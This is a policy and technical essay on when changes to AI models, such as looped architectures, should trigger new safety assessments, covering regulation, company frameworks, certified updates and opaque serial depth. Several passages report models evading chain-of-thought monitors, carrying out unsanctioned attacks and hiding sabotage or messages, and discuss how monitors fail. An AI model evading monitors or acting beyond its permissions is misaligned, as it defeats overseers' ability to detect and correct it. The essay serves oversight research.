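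$$P(\text{clean record} \mid x_A, x_B) = (1-x_A)^n$$

The new model's failure rate doesn't appear on the right-hand side, so for any given $x_A$, the record is equally probable whether the new model never fails or always fails. The record can therefore change our beliefs about the new model only if we already believe that the two rates are connected.

The assumption that the new version is "no worse" than the old one is one such connection, but others can also work. Some nuclear assessments treat the failure rates of old and new systems as draws from a common distribution, on the grounds that the same process produced both systems. Littlewood and colleagues object that the assessor then has to specify that distribution and show that the systems are similar, which is especially hard for software.

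A developer could also make the weaker assumption that the new model fails at most ten times as often as the old one. Someone who is 90% confident that the new model is no worse might be 98% confident of this. Before anyone tests the new model, the same subtraction as before then gives 93% confidence that it fails less than 3 times in 1,000.

Strigini (2025) recommends keeping a "backup" claim of this kind, a looser bound that the assessor holds with more confidence than the main one. Suppose the developer is 85% confident that the new model's failure rate is below 3 in 10,000 and 99% confident that it is below 1 in 100. The worst-case expected failure rate is then about 1.2%, compared with 15% without the backup. The developer could establish the backup by running about 460 trials of the new model without a failure.

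Direct testing is also the solution for a developer who can't defend any assumption about the change. Restoring the original bound of 3 in 10,000 takes another 10,000 clean trials, and those trials have to resemble real use as closely as the first 10,000 did.

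## When do rules and company policies require a new assessment?

Running thousands of new trials after every update would be slow and expensive, so developers and regulators need a way to decide when an earlier assessment is no longer valid. Most of their rules name a trigger for a new assessment, such as a rise in test scores, a large amount of extra training or a gap of six months. A trigger can fail to prompt a new assessment if the developer changes something it doesn't measure.

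### The EU's "similarly safe or safer" models

The EU's AI Act places extra safety duties on developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk. According to CSET's *How to Comply with the AI Act* (2025), these are currently models trained with more than $10^{25}$ FLOPs. Developers can show that they meet the duties by following a voluntary code of practice, published on 10 July 2025.

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, requires a developer to identify a model's systemic risks, analyse them, decide whether they are acceptable and report to the EU's AI Office before putting the model on the market. The risks the developer assesses must include weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. It doesn't have to repeat parts of earlier assessments that are "still appropriate".

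The Code relaxes some duties for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference model must have completed the full assessment with an acceptable result or, even without that assessment, have been on the market before 10 July 2025. The developer must also know enough about the reference model's design and behaviour, which the Code assumes is true if the developer built it. There must be no other reasonable grounds to think the reference model's risks are unacceptable.

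The new model then has to meet three conditions:

1. The developer doesn't foresee any materially different way for the new model to cause the harm.
2. Its scores on relevant "light-weight benchmarks" are all equal to or lower than the reference model's, within a negligible margin of error. The developer may disregard minor gains in capability that don't materially increase the risk.
3. The developer knows of no difference that could foreseeably increase the risk materially, and has no other reasonable grounds to think that it has increased.

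The third condition lists "relevant architectural details", along with capabilities, propensities, affordances (such as access to tools) and safety measures. A new architecture is therefore acceptable unless the developer could reasonably foresee that it makes the model materially riskier. Training methods are not on the list, but the list is only illustrative. A new training objective would count if the developer knew it had changed the model's propensities. In its report to the AI Office, the developer must also describe any differences in training method and data.

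The condition covers only known differences, so developers have little incentive to look for more. A company that has never measured how well monitors can follow its new model's reasoning doesn't know of any decline. To limit this problem, the Code calls for a wide safety margin for uncertainty and measurement error.

A model can qualify for one risk and not for another. Where it qualifies, the developer doesn't have to hire independent evaluators before release or publish a summary of its report. The developer also doesn't have to give outside researchers free access after release, which would normally include the model's chains of thought and a version with as few safeguards as possible. If the model qualifies for every risk, the developer can also skip the six-monthly update to the report.

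Outside testing may be the most important of these duties. In AISI's simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks more often than its predecessor, while OpenAI's own planted-target test had suggested the opposite. A developer using the exemption still has to run its own evaluations and explain to the AI Office why the model qualifies.

If the reference model stops qualifying, for instance because new evidence shows that its risks are unacceptable, the developer has six months to find another reference or complete the work it had skipped. The Code does not stop a developer from replacing the reference model with each new version. Suppose every version scores one point higher than the last, and the developer treats each gain as minor. After ten versions, the model scores ten points higher than the first reference, although each comparison showed a gain of only one point.

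### Changes after release

Developers must also update their report to the AI Office if something has "materially undermined" their reasons for accepting a model's risks. Examples include further training, access to new tools, more computing power when the model runs, and a serious incident involving a similar model. A developer that causes such a change deliberately must finish a new assessment before releasing the changed version. Developers must also state in advance which foreseeable conditions would invalidate their reasons, much as Anthropic did in its 2025 pilot report.

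The Code explicitly covers the kind of change seen in Astra. If a model's chain of thought has become less legible to people, the developer should tell the AI Office. The developer should also summarise any new architecture that materially improves on the state of the art in capability or efficiency. But these are duties to disclose, and such changes require a new assessment only if they also undermine the reasons for accepting the risk.

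Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a large pretraining run starts a new model, and any later changes by the same developer count as part of that model. Another company that modifies the model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For an original trained with $3 \times 10^{25}$ FLOPs, a third is $10^{25}$ FLOPs. A company that can't find out or estimate the original figure uses a third of the legal threshold instead, which is about $3.3 \times 10^{24}$ FLOPs for a model with systemic risk.

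A company can change an architecture with far less computing power than that. DeepSeek originally pretrained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens and later used 944 billion, about 6% as many, to introduce sparse attention. A company could do the same to someone else's model without coming near the threshold.

### What the companies promise

Anthropic used to decide when a new assessment was due partly by effective compute, which adjusts raw computing power for improvements in method, much like the compute-equivalent gain described earlier. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) required a full assessment when effective compute had grown at least fourfold since the last fully assessed model, or after six months' worth of fine-tuning and similar improvements.

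The company had trouble with such triggers from the start. In its policy's public history, Anthropic (2026) recounts that it finished one early round of evaluations three days late, when the required interval was three months. It extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. The first policy also required tests with a large enough safety buffer to cover a sixfold increase in scale. Anthropic admitted that its methods could not confidently predict the effects of such an increase, and relied on observation and rough estimates. It thought the danger was small as long as capabilities improved smoothly with scale, but warned that it might need proper predictions later.

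Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective from 8 July, relies on time and judgement instead. The company publishes a risk report every three to six months and doesn't need a new one for each release. It must publish a separate analysis when it releases a model that is "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks it has publicly analysed. For a model in internal use, it has 30 days to publish an analysis after determining that the model could pose risks from misalignment or automated research that "significantly exceed" those it has analysed.

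A release that is harder to monitor but no more capable would not meet the first trigger, but it might meet the second once Anthropic's own staff use the model. The 2025 pilot report listed a new reasoning mechanism as grounds for a full revision, but it is not listed among the current triggers.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers any new or updated deployment that has "a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold" if no existing safeguards report addresses its risks. Examples include every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release externally, an incremental update with "unexpectedly significant increases in capability", and a change in how people can use a model that makes the old report "no longer reasonably applicable". OpenAI expects to reuse most safeguards from one deployment to the next. But if a model has already reached a high-risk capability threshold and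 OpenAI finds that the model can undermine its safeguards, the case for those safeguards has to account for this.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company meets its legal duties in California and the EU. Under the EU Code, a developer can skip a six-monthly update if the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances haven't changed. OpenAI's version of this exemption mentions only capabilities, so it would cover a model that had become more deceptive but no more capable, which the Code's exemption would not.

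However, OpenAI's framework treats evading a monitor as a capability. Its second tier of loss-of-control risk describes a model that can do expert-level work and reliably evade detection, including by a chain-of-thought monitor. In the third tier, monitoring the model and its reasoning can't reliably rule out that it is escaping human control. OpenAI calls most of these tiers exploratory.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) requires an assessment before the first external release of a new frontier model. For later versions, the company asks whether it has made a "substantial modification". A change counts as one only if the model has "meaningful new capabilities or material increases in performance" and the increase could materially undermine the reasons for accepting the risk. To judge whether capabilities or performance have increased enough, the company looks at the model's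 origin, size, types of input and output, and general benchmark scores. A version that is riskier for reasons other than capability doesn't count as a substantial modification.

Google DeepMind also tracks a model's stealth, meaning its ability to get around basic oversight. The company reviews the risk periodically once it can't rule out that a model's stealth and awareness of its situation would together let the model significantly undermine human control. Those reviews could reveal a change that didn't show up in the benchmark scores.

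### State laws on modified models

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A developer must publish a transparency report by the time it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk.

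The law doesn't define "substantially modified", but large developers have to explain in a published framework how they decide what counts. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, which serves this purpose in California, doesn't define the term either. The closest it comes is stating that OpenAI may run "lighter-touch" evaluations when it releases an updated model or has reason to think a model's risks have materially changed.

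New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 both take effect on 1 January 2027. The amended text of the RAISE Act closely follows California's law, including on substantially modified versions, and SB 315 is similar. SB 315 is also the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Those audits are due every year, whether or not a developer decides that its model has changed enough to need a new assessment.

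### Approving changes in advance

Medical device makers faced the problem of frequent updates earlier. US rules require a manufacturer to make a new submission to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for a change, such as a design change, that "could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of the device". For software that learns from new data, this could mean a submission for every important retraining.

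In December 2022 Congress gave the FDA clear authority to approve a predetermined change control plan along with a medical device. In the plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it intends, explains how it will carry out and test each one, and assesses their benefits and risks. It can then make those changes without a new submission, as long as it follows the plan and the device keeps its intended use.

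Suppose a program detects collapsed lungs in X-rays. The plan might allow the manufacturer to retrain it on images from new scanners, as long as it still finds at least 92% of cases in a test set separate from the training data. If a retrained version finds only 90%, the manufacturer can't release it under the plan. Replacing the program's network with an untried design would also need a new submission, unless the plan described that change.

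The AI Act has a similar provision for high-risk AI systems that keep learning after release. If the provider specified a change at the first assessment, making it later doesn't count as a substantial modification. This could suit the continually learning models described earlier, because nobody could repeat a full assessment every few hours.

Such a plan is harder to write for a general-purpose model. The X-ray program performs one task, so the manufacturer can test nearly everything that matters about it. A language model's developer could specify limits on further fine-tuning and a minimum catch rate for the monitor, but the sycophantic version of GPT-4o would have passed if nobody had thought to include a test for sycophancy. The developer would still have to state its acceptance criteria before seeing the results.

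### Changes to a nuclear plant

Under the US nuclear rule 10 CFR 50.59, a plant's operator may make many changes without permission, but must first compare them with the accidents and equipment failures covered by the approved safety analysis. The rule, as revised in 1999, lists eight conditions. If a change meets any of them, the operator must obtain a licence amendment before making it. Four of the conditions cover changes that would more than minimally increase the likelihood or consequences of an accident or malfunction already in the analysis. Two others cover changes that could create a new type of accident, or a malfunction "with a different result" from any in the analysis.

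An operator also can't switch to a different method of calculating whether a plant is safe unless the regulator has approved that method for that purpose. Otherwise, the operator could make a dangerous change look acceptable by changing the calculation.

None of the conditions refers to the plant's power output. This helped when operators began replacing analogue controls with digital ones. A digital controller can do the same job more accurately. But if several backup channels run the same software, a single fault could disable them all at once, which the original analysis may not have covered. The new architecture can therefore require approval even if the equipment performs just as well.

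For an AI model, the safety case would be the equivalent of the approved analysis. The developer would compare each change with the failures the case covers and the methods used to rule them out. Many AI companies would first have to write a safety case detailed enough for this comparison.

### The same scores with a new architecture

Suppose a company trains a replacement for a model it fully assessed four months ago, starting from new random weights and using the same amount of compute, $2 \times 10^{26}$ FLOPs. The new model passes its activations through its layers four times. The company's tests show that the two models' scores match on every benchmark, but that the time horizon without written reasoning has risen from 4 minutes to 30. They also show that a monitor that caught 95% of the old model's staged sabotage catches 70% of the new model's.

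| Rule | Does it require a new assessment? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code, full assessment | Yes | This is a newly pretrained model |
| EU Code, exemption for similarly safe models | Not available for loss of control, possibly available for other risks | Weaker monitoring foreseeably raises the risk of losing control |
| AI Act threshold for modifiers | No | The company isn't modifying another company's model |
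| Anthropic, 2025 policy | No | Effective compute hasn't risen and six months haven't passed |
| Anthropic, current policy | Possibly, within 30 days | The model isn't more capable, but may pose significantly more risk in internal use |
| OpenAI | Yes for capabilities, probably for safeguards | OpenAI tests every frontier model it releases, and evading a monitor can raise the risk tier |
| Google DeepMind | Yes for a new frontier model, probably not for a later version | Later versions need a rise in capability |
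| California and New York | Yes, in the form of a published report | This is a new frontier model |
| Illinois, audit | From 2028, at the next yearly date | The audit doesn't depend on a change |
| A plan like the FDA's | Yes, unless the plan describes this change | The design is new |
| A rule like 10 CFR 50.59 | Yes | The monitor is more than minimally more likely to fail |

Several of these requirements apply only because the company is releasing a new model. If it had instead added the loops to the existing model through further training and kept the old name, Google DeepMind's policy would probably require no new assessment. California's law would require a report only if the company considered the model substantially modified. The EU Code would still require one before release if the company accepted that weaker monitoring had materially undermined its earlier reasoning. Companies can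 name their models as they like, so rules that treat new models and new versions differently are easy to apply inconsistently.

The results also depend on whether the company measured the change. Without the tests of unwritten reasoning and monitoring, it would see only that the two models had the same scores, and fewer of the triggers that rely on judgement would be met. The nuclear approach would work better here because it requires the operator to examine the effects of a design change before making it.

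### How good are compute and capability as triggers?

A developer knows roughly how much computing power it will use before training begins, so a compute threshold can apply before there is a model to test. Outsiders can also estimate compute from the number of chips and the length of the training run. Test scores come later, but two teams that run the same test in the same way should get similar results. Terms like "materially" are more open to interpretation, and a company with a planned launch date has an incentive to decide that a change isn't material.

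Narrow triggers also save effort. Developers change some part of the architecture in most releases, usually without harm, as with DeepSeek's sparse attention. If every such change required a full assessment, evaluators would have less time for the dangerous changes.

Capability triggers can also draw attention to problems they don't measure, such as how to monitor a model before its release. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) said that the evidence about Astra and the attack on Hugging Face had made work on monitoring, alignment and containment during training more urgent.

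The argument against using compute as a trigger is that new methods can bring large gains with little additional compute, as when DeepSeek made R1 from V3's pretrained model. Effective compute is meant to account for such improvements, but someone first has to estimate how much extra compute the new method is equivalent to, and that amount can depend on scale. In the earlier example of two crossing scaling curves, switching to the new design would meet a threshold of a fourfold increase in effective compute at 10,000 times the pilot's compute, but not at 100 times.

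Capability is also becoming harder to measure. In February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automated AI research, but said ruling this out required assessments that were "more subjective than we would like". Capability triggers are therefore easier to dispute now than when models failed most of the tests.

A more basic objection is that risk can rise while capability stays the same, as in the hypothetical. This may be fairly common, because developers often adopt a new architecture to get the same performance at lower cost. A cheaper model with unchanged scores could easily fail to set off the triggers that a new flagship model would.

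Regulators could add a trigger based on monitoring, such as a fall of five percentage points in the share of staged sabotage that a monitor catches. This would be measurable too, but the result would depend on the test. Astra was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol from its reasoning but easier from its actions. A company that could choose the test after seeing the results could usually avoid the trigger, so the rule would have to specify the test in advance. The test would also need to include attempts to hide the sabotage, since monitors did much worse when testers told Astra to misbehave covertly.

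All three companies mostly decide for themselves whether a trigger has fired. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* criticises that framework for relying on internal judgement with limited external accountability. Anthropic's policy requires an outside review of a risk report when the report omits important information and covers a "highly capable" model, which GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* calls a very high bar. The other case is when the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps to oversee the company, asks for a review.

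Nuclear operators also make the first judgement themselves, but they have to write down why a change doesn't need approval, keep the record for inspectors and send the regulator a summary at least every two years. An AI regulator could require the same of AI companies without first settling which numbers to use. It would then know which changes companies had decided not to reassess, which outsiders currently have no reliable way to find out.

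## Can the effects of a change be limited before it is made?

Developers can restrict a change before they make it, so that some bad effects become impossible or less likely, as well as assess the model afterwards. They can prove that a restriction works for small networks and narrow properties, but for large language models they have to rely on design limits, experiments on smaller models and promises to stop.

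### Certified updates

Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, set out to guarantee that a model keeps a property whatever data its developer trains it on next. They treat the model's weights $\theta$ as a point in a space with one dimension for each weight. Around that point, they look for a region $T$ in which every set of weights has an acceptable failure rate:

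$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\big[\phi(\theta',x,y)\big] \le \delta \quad\text{for every } \theta' \in T$$

Here $x$ is an input, $y$ is the right answer and $P$ is the distribution they come from. The function $\phi$ is 1 for a failure and 0 for a success, and $\delta$ is the highest acceptable failure rate. Once the developer has found such a region, they can use any training method. If the new weights fall outside the region, the developer moves them to the nearest point inside it, and the property holds without another test.

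In practice the region is usually a box, with a lower and an upper limit for each weight. The researchers check a box by working out, layer by layer, the lowest and highest values each unit could take for any weights inside it. This takes at most four times as much computation as an ordinary pass through the network. They then enlarge the box as far as the failure rate allows.

Suppose a model multiplies its input by a single weight, currently 1, and an output above 1.5 is unsafe. For an input of 1, any weight up to 1.5 is safe. If new training raises the weight to 1.8, the developer cuts it back to 1.5. The output stays within the limit, but the model may lose part of what it has just learned.

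The networks in the experiments were small. One had two convolutional layers with eight channels each and a final dense layer, and it learned to recognise handwritten digits two at a time. In ResNet18, a standard image classifier, the updates changed only the last layer. To detect hate speech, the researchers trained only a linear classifier on the outputs of five fixed language models. Such a classifier has thousands of weights rather than billions. The method generally did about as well as existing ways to stop a model forgetting earlier tasks, and it guaranteed a minimum accuracy.

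Large networks would be much harder, because the method treats related quantities as independent and so calculates ranges that are too wide. If a number lies between 0 and 1, subtracting it from itself always gives 0, but this kind of calculation gives a range from −1 to 1. The errors build up with depth, so the method would allow hardly any change to the weights in a deep network's early layers.

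The largest box isn't always the most useful. In one experiment with digits, a model confined to its box reached only 20% accuracy on a second task. When the researchers used sample data from that task to choose which weights could change, accuracy rose to 73%. The method is therefore more useful to a developer who knows roughly what the next update is for.

The guarantee also depends on how many examples the developer used to estimate the failure rate. With $N$ examples and 95% confidence, the researchers' correction adds $\sqrt{\ln 20/(2N)}$ to the estimate, or about 4 percentage points for 1,000 examples. To certify a failure rate below 3 in 10,000, a developer would need about 17 million examples, even if the model failed on none of them anywhere in the box. The proof covers only the property in the formula, so a box certified for refusing weapons requests wouldn't prevent new training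 from making the model deceptive.

### Why a new architecture voids the certificate

The box limits one particular list of weights, and the proof holds only if the network always uses those weights in the same way. A successor with more layers has a different list, so the old limits don't apply to it.

Looping a model's layers could break the guarantee even if the weights stay the same. If the one-weight model passes its input through its layer four times, the output for an input of 1 is $w^4$. A weight of 1.5 is still inside the certified range, but the output is now about 5.1. The developer would have to calculate a new range, which ends at about 1.11.

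New representations can cause the same problem. The hate-speech classifiers take as input numbers that a language model produces. If the supplier retrains that model, the numbers will mean something different, even though the classifiers' own weights haven't changed.

The method is therefore best suited to changing small components between major versions, such as a safety filter that reads the activity of a fixed model. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues suggest it could support the kind of change plan that the FDA approves in advance.

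### Limiting computation that leaves no text

To limit the architecture itself, a developer needs a quantity that it can calculate for any network. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) proposes opaque serial depth, the length of the longest chain of computation that a model can carry out without producing something people can read.

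The three Google DeepMind researchers break the computation into simple steps, such as adding two numbers, and count only those that must happen one after another. Four multiplications done at the same time count as one step. Adding four numbers takes two steps, because the network can add two pairs at once and then combine the results. Adding $n$ numbers takes $\log_2 n$ steps, rounded up.

A network with one input, two hidden layers of four units each and one output has a total depth of 9. The first hidden layer takes 2 steps, one to multiply and one to apply ReLU. The second takes 4 steps, one to multiply, two to add four numbers and one to apply ReLU. The output takes 3 steps, one to multiply and two to add four numbers.

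A shorter way to compute the same function may exist, so this method gives only an upper limit. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' hand calculations gave limits of 4,490 for the version of Gemma 3 with 1 billion weights and 11,662 for the one with 27 billion. Their free software takes seconds instead of hours but gives limits about 28% higher.

Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, use slightly different basic steps and give an approximate formula for an ordinary transformer:

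$$\text{depth} \approx L\,\big(4\lceil\log_2 d\rceil + \lceil\log_2 S\rceil + 17\big)$$

$L$ is the number of layers, $d$ is the length of the list of numbers passed from one layer to the next, and $S$ is the number of tokens the model is reading. With $d$ = 8,192 and $S$ = 131,072, each layer adds 4 × 13 + 17 + 17 = 86 steps. As before, a layer inside a loop counts once for every pass.

| Design | Layer steps without readable text | Approximate depth |
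|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer with 60 layers | 60 | 5,160 |
| The same, but twice as wide | 60 | 5,400 |
| 40 of the 60 layers used twice | 100 | 8,600 |
| 40 of the 60 layers used four times | 180 | 15,480 |
| 40 of the 60 layers used 32 times | 1,300 | 111,800 |
| 60 layers, with 500 steps of reasoning fed back as activity instead of text | 30,000 | 2,580,000 |

Doubling the width adds less than 5% to the depth, so depth rises slowly as ordinary models grow. Sheffield and colleagues report that no open-weight model that reasons in text has a depth above 17,000. Under a ceiling of 10,000, the model in the table could make two passes but not four.

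A developer can apply such a ceiling before training starts, because the calculation needs only the architecture, the training recipe and how the company will run the model. If the number of passes is adjustable, the ceiling should be calculated for the largest number anyone will use.

### What a low depth does not guarantee

The measured depth depends heavily on what counts as readable. DiffusionGemma, a Google model, refines a whole block of text over many steps. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) reports a depth of 608,016 if people can't read the information that passes between steps, and 23,571 if they can. The matching ordinary Gemma model has a depth of 21,235, so DiffusionGemma is 28.6 times as deep in the first case and 1.1 times as deep in the second.

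Sheffield and colleagues set out a rule for such decisions. A model's text counts as readable if the model learned to produce it by imitating human media and the developer has not since added new kinds of output or trained the model to use its tokens as a code for something else. The text still counts as readable after ordinary reinforcement learning, even if that training makes it garbled. They chose this rule because nobody can know before training how clear the text will be.

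A model with low depth may still write unclearly or dishonestly, or leave out what a monitor is looking for, because a ceiling on depth limits only how much sequential work the model can do between one token and the next. A decision to cheat may need very little such work. OpenAI put Astra's depth within a factor of two of GPT-4's, but Astra's reasoning was still less informative to monitors than its predecessor's. Sheffield and colleagues point out that even a doubling equals years of ordinary growth in depth.

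An evaluator also has to know whether all the passes through a loop share one cache. If they do, the depth grows with the length of the response. A shared cache is part of one proposed explanation for Astra's arithmetic results.

A shallow model trained on a deeper model's outputs might learn skills it could not have developed alone, such as hiding messages in ordinary text. Sheffield and colleagues therefore want companies to disclose when they train on the outputs of deeper models.

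### Matched comparisons

Only an experiment can show how a design affects behaviour. In a matched comparison, the developer trains small models on the same data, with one feature changed between them. It then measures their loss, how often they refuse harmful requests, how often they exploit flawed rewards, how much of their misbehaviour a monitor catches, and how much they can do without writing out their reasoning. Repeating the comparison at several model sizes shows whether the differences grow with size.

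OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes an experiment of roughly this kind. OpenAI trained a family of models whose pretraining compute varied by a factor of 100, then gave them all the same reinforcement learning on mathematics, science and coding. It compared them at equal capability, because a larger model can solve a given problem with less written reasoning. Smaller models that reasoned for longer were generally easier to monitor than larger ones with similar ability.

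The experiment varied size, so it doesn't show what a loop would do. OpenAI also trained each model only once, and one of them was noticeably off the trend, possibly by chance. Suppose the share of sabotage a monitor catches varies between identical runs with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points. The difference between two single runs then has a standard deviation of 5.7 points, enough to hide a real effect of 5 points. Averaging six runs of each design reduces the standard deviation of the difference to 2.3 points.

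Changes can also interact. Suppose a developer wants to add loops and to penalise long reasoning, and measures how much sabotage a monitor catches:

| | No penalty on length | Penalty on length |
|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary model** | 95% | 92% |
| **Looped model** | 93% | 70% |

The loop alone causes a drop of 2 points and the penalty alone causes a drop of 3, so the developer would expect about 90% with both. The actual figure is 70%, perhaps because the looped model can more easily do without the text that the penalty discourages. A developer can find such effects only by training models that combine the changes. Five changes give 32 possible designs, or 16 if the developer combines at most two changes at a time. Training 16 designs at three sizes, with six runs at each size, takes 288 runs.

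Even then, the results may not hold for a much larger model. Suppose the time horizon without written reasoning doubles with each step up in size for ordinary models and triples for looped ones. If both start at 1 second, they reach 2 and 3 seconds after one step, a difference a test could easily miss. After five steps, they reach 32 and 243 seconds.

A developer also can't measure some safety properties in small models, because a model that can't carry out sabotage can't hide it. As described earlier, control over written reasoning fell during reinforcement learning in a small OLMo model but rose in Astra.

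Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) suggests a measure that could give earlier warning. It compares a model's overall improvement after a change with its improvement when it works without written reasoning. Suppose past changes raised both by about the same amount, but a new design raises overall ability by 3 points and ability without written reasoning by 9. The developer would have good reason to suspect that the design makes the model harder to monitor, even if the model still wrote out most of its reasoning.

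Such comparisons could also settle disagreements about causes. In September, Gizmodo reported that Tomek Korbak of OpenAI attributed Astra's lower monitorability to greater intelligence rather than to changes in architecture. In November, Inc. Russia reported that OpenAI researchers who studied models from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra had linked the loss of transparency to architecture, training methods and cost-saving as well as capability. If the second report is accurate, the company's view has changed.

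### OpenAI's undefined limit

A company that can't predict the effect of a change can still promise to stop if the effect is bad. At Astra's launch, Pachocki said OpenAI would not accept a loss of its ability to monitor alignment beyond a certain level. "We will withhold scaling until we can regain enough confidence", he added, according to TechRadar's *Why is there so much worry about OpenAI Astra*.

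OpenAI made a similar promise in the system card and said it would share more about its approach in the coming months. As of early December 2026, it does not seem to have published a definition of the limit. Outsiders don't know which tests count, what score would be too low or what the company would do first if a model failed.

The system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November, reported that in some tests the model was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading chain-of-thought monitoring. Monitors that saw both reasoning and actions could still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, wrote that OpenAI did not seem to have a plan to fix this. The release was presumably within the limit, but nobody outside the company can check this or tell how much further monitoring could decline.

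In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki wrote that OpenAI would hold back scaling on its own if necessary. But he doesn't think promises by single companies are enough, and he called for widely mandated safety standards that outside auditors, government agencies or international bodies would enforce.

### Should an agreement cover results or designs?

Developers could agree on a minimum standard for monitoring, or they could agree not to build designs that reason at length without text. *What is the right way to do a ban on neuralese* contains a debate between these two positions. (Neuralese is a nickname for reasoning in a model's internal numbers instead of words.)

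Under the opening proposal, companies would use a model internally only if it can't complete difficult sabotage tasks without a monitor catching it, even when testers try hard to help it. The monitor could use any interpretability tool that the company uses in practice. Because the requirement applies to results, companies would be free to choose their designs. A company whose new architecture made the model's text less useful for monitoring could compensate with better tools for reading the model's internal activity. If that failed, it could remove the architecture from its next model.

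A reply in the same discussion argues for restricting the design as well. By the time anyone can run the sabotage tests, the company has paid for the training run and its staff want to release the model. They will argue about whether the testers helped the model too much, and the company will be tempted to fine-tune the model a little instead of starting an expensive new run. The tests also cover only behaviour that someone thought to look for, while reading the model's written reasoning can reveal problems nobody expected.

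The proposer answers that it is easier to persuade a company to drop a design once there is clear evidence that it is harmful. But if a design makes unwritten reasoning improve faster from one generation to the next, the first model may look normal, and the company may depend on the design by the time the trend is clear. The reply therefore suggests combining both kinds of commitment. That seems better, because a limit on depth applies before the money is spent, and the sabotage tests can catch failures that depth doesn't predict.

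### Costs and the problem of rivals

Olson argues in *Altman's Opaque AI Is creating a new security dilemma* that models that disclose less of their reasoning could be cheaper and more powerful, which gives companies a commercial reason to build them.

OpenAI's experiment gives an idea of why a more readable model can need more computation. A model does roughly two operations per active weight for each token, so a model with 100 billion active weights that writes 1,000 tokens uses $2\times10^{14}$ operations. If a more readable model with 25 billion active weights needs 10,000 tokens to reach the same answer, it uses $5\times10^{14}$, or 2.5 times as many. OpenAI calls this kind of extra computation a monitorability tax. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, advises developers to consider forgoing a small gain in capability if it would make the chain of thought much harder to read.

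A company that accepts the drawbacks of keeping its models monitorable may lose customers to one that doesn't. Daniel Kokotajlo told Pachocki that others might go further with less monitorable designs even if OpenAI didn't, according to Fortune (2026). Pachocki had said he wanted to prevent "a race into unmonitorability" (TNW, 2026). A developer could also end up with deeper designs without intending to hide anything. Sheffield and colleagues found that Moonshot's Kimi K3 has an unusually high depth per layer because of its type of attention, which they consider somewhat concerning.

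The advantage of breaking an agreement may be small, since the looped models described earlier gave mixed results for the same training compute. A company that breaks the agreement also loses written reasoning that could help explain an incident like the Hugging Face attack.

Cheating might also be fairly easy to detect. Redwood Research proposes that outside evaluators interview employees to verify each company's figures for depth, and that employees have a way to report false figures. The evaluators wouldn't need to see the architecture. The reports would cover internal prototypes as well as released models, because a design is easier to abandon early in research.

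These replies are weaker against a company that never joins, and they would be harder to sustain if unwritten reasoning turned out to be far more efficient. Whether designs that use it will take over is one of the main expert disagreements listed in UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, which draws on 25 interviews. An agreement would be hardest to keep if these designs did take over, because companies would then be giving up the most. Companies may therefore find it easier to sign one now, before they have invested heavily in these designs.

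### When to stop and when to go back

A developer can combine these limits by starting with the cheapest:

1. Before any training, calculate the planned model's depth at the largest number of passes. If it is above the company's ceiling, change the design.
2. Choose the monitoring tests and write down the lowest acceptable scores.
3. Train matched models at several sizes, including pairs of changes. Drop a feature if its effect on safety gets worse with size, even if the effect is still small.
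4. During the full run, test the model after pretraining and repeatedly during reinforcement learning, and save a copy before each stage.
5. Before employees use the model, give it as much help as possible to evade the monitor, and measure how often it succeeds.
6. After release, use certified regions for updates to small components, as long as the main model stays fixed.

The scores in step 2 have to allow for chance. Suppose the monitor must catch at least 90% of staged sabotage and the developer stages 500 attempts. The monitor then has to catch about 460 of them for the developer to be 95% confident that the true rate is above 90%, so the model fails if the monitor catches only 450.

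If a model fails the test, the developer should return to the last saved copy that passed. If the architecture caused the problem, every copy from that run may fail, and the developer would then have to keep the previous version in service while it trains a new model. Fine-tuning the failed model until it passes is riskier, because the model may learn to pass the test without becoming easier to monitor in other situations.

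Going back to an old version can't undo a theft of weights or an attack on another company. The Hugging Face attack happened before any release that could have been canceled. If monitoring fails its test, the developer therefore has to stop before giving the model tools and a network connection.
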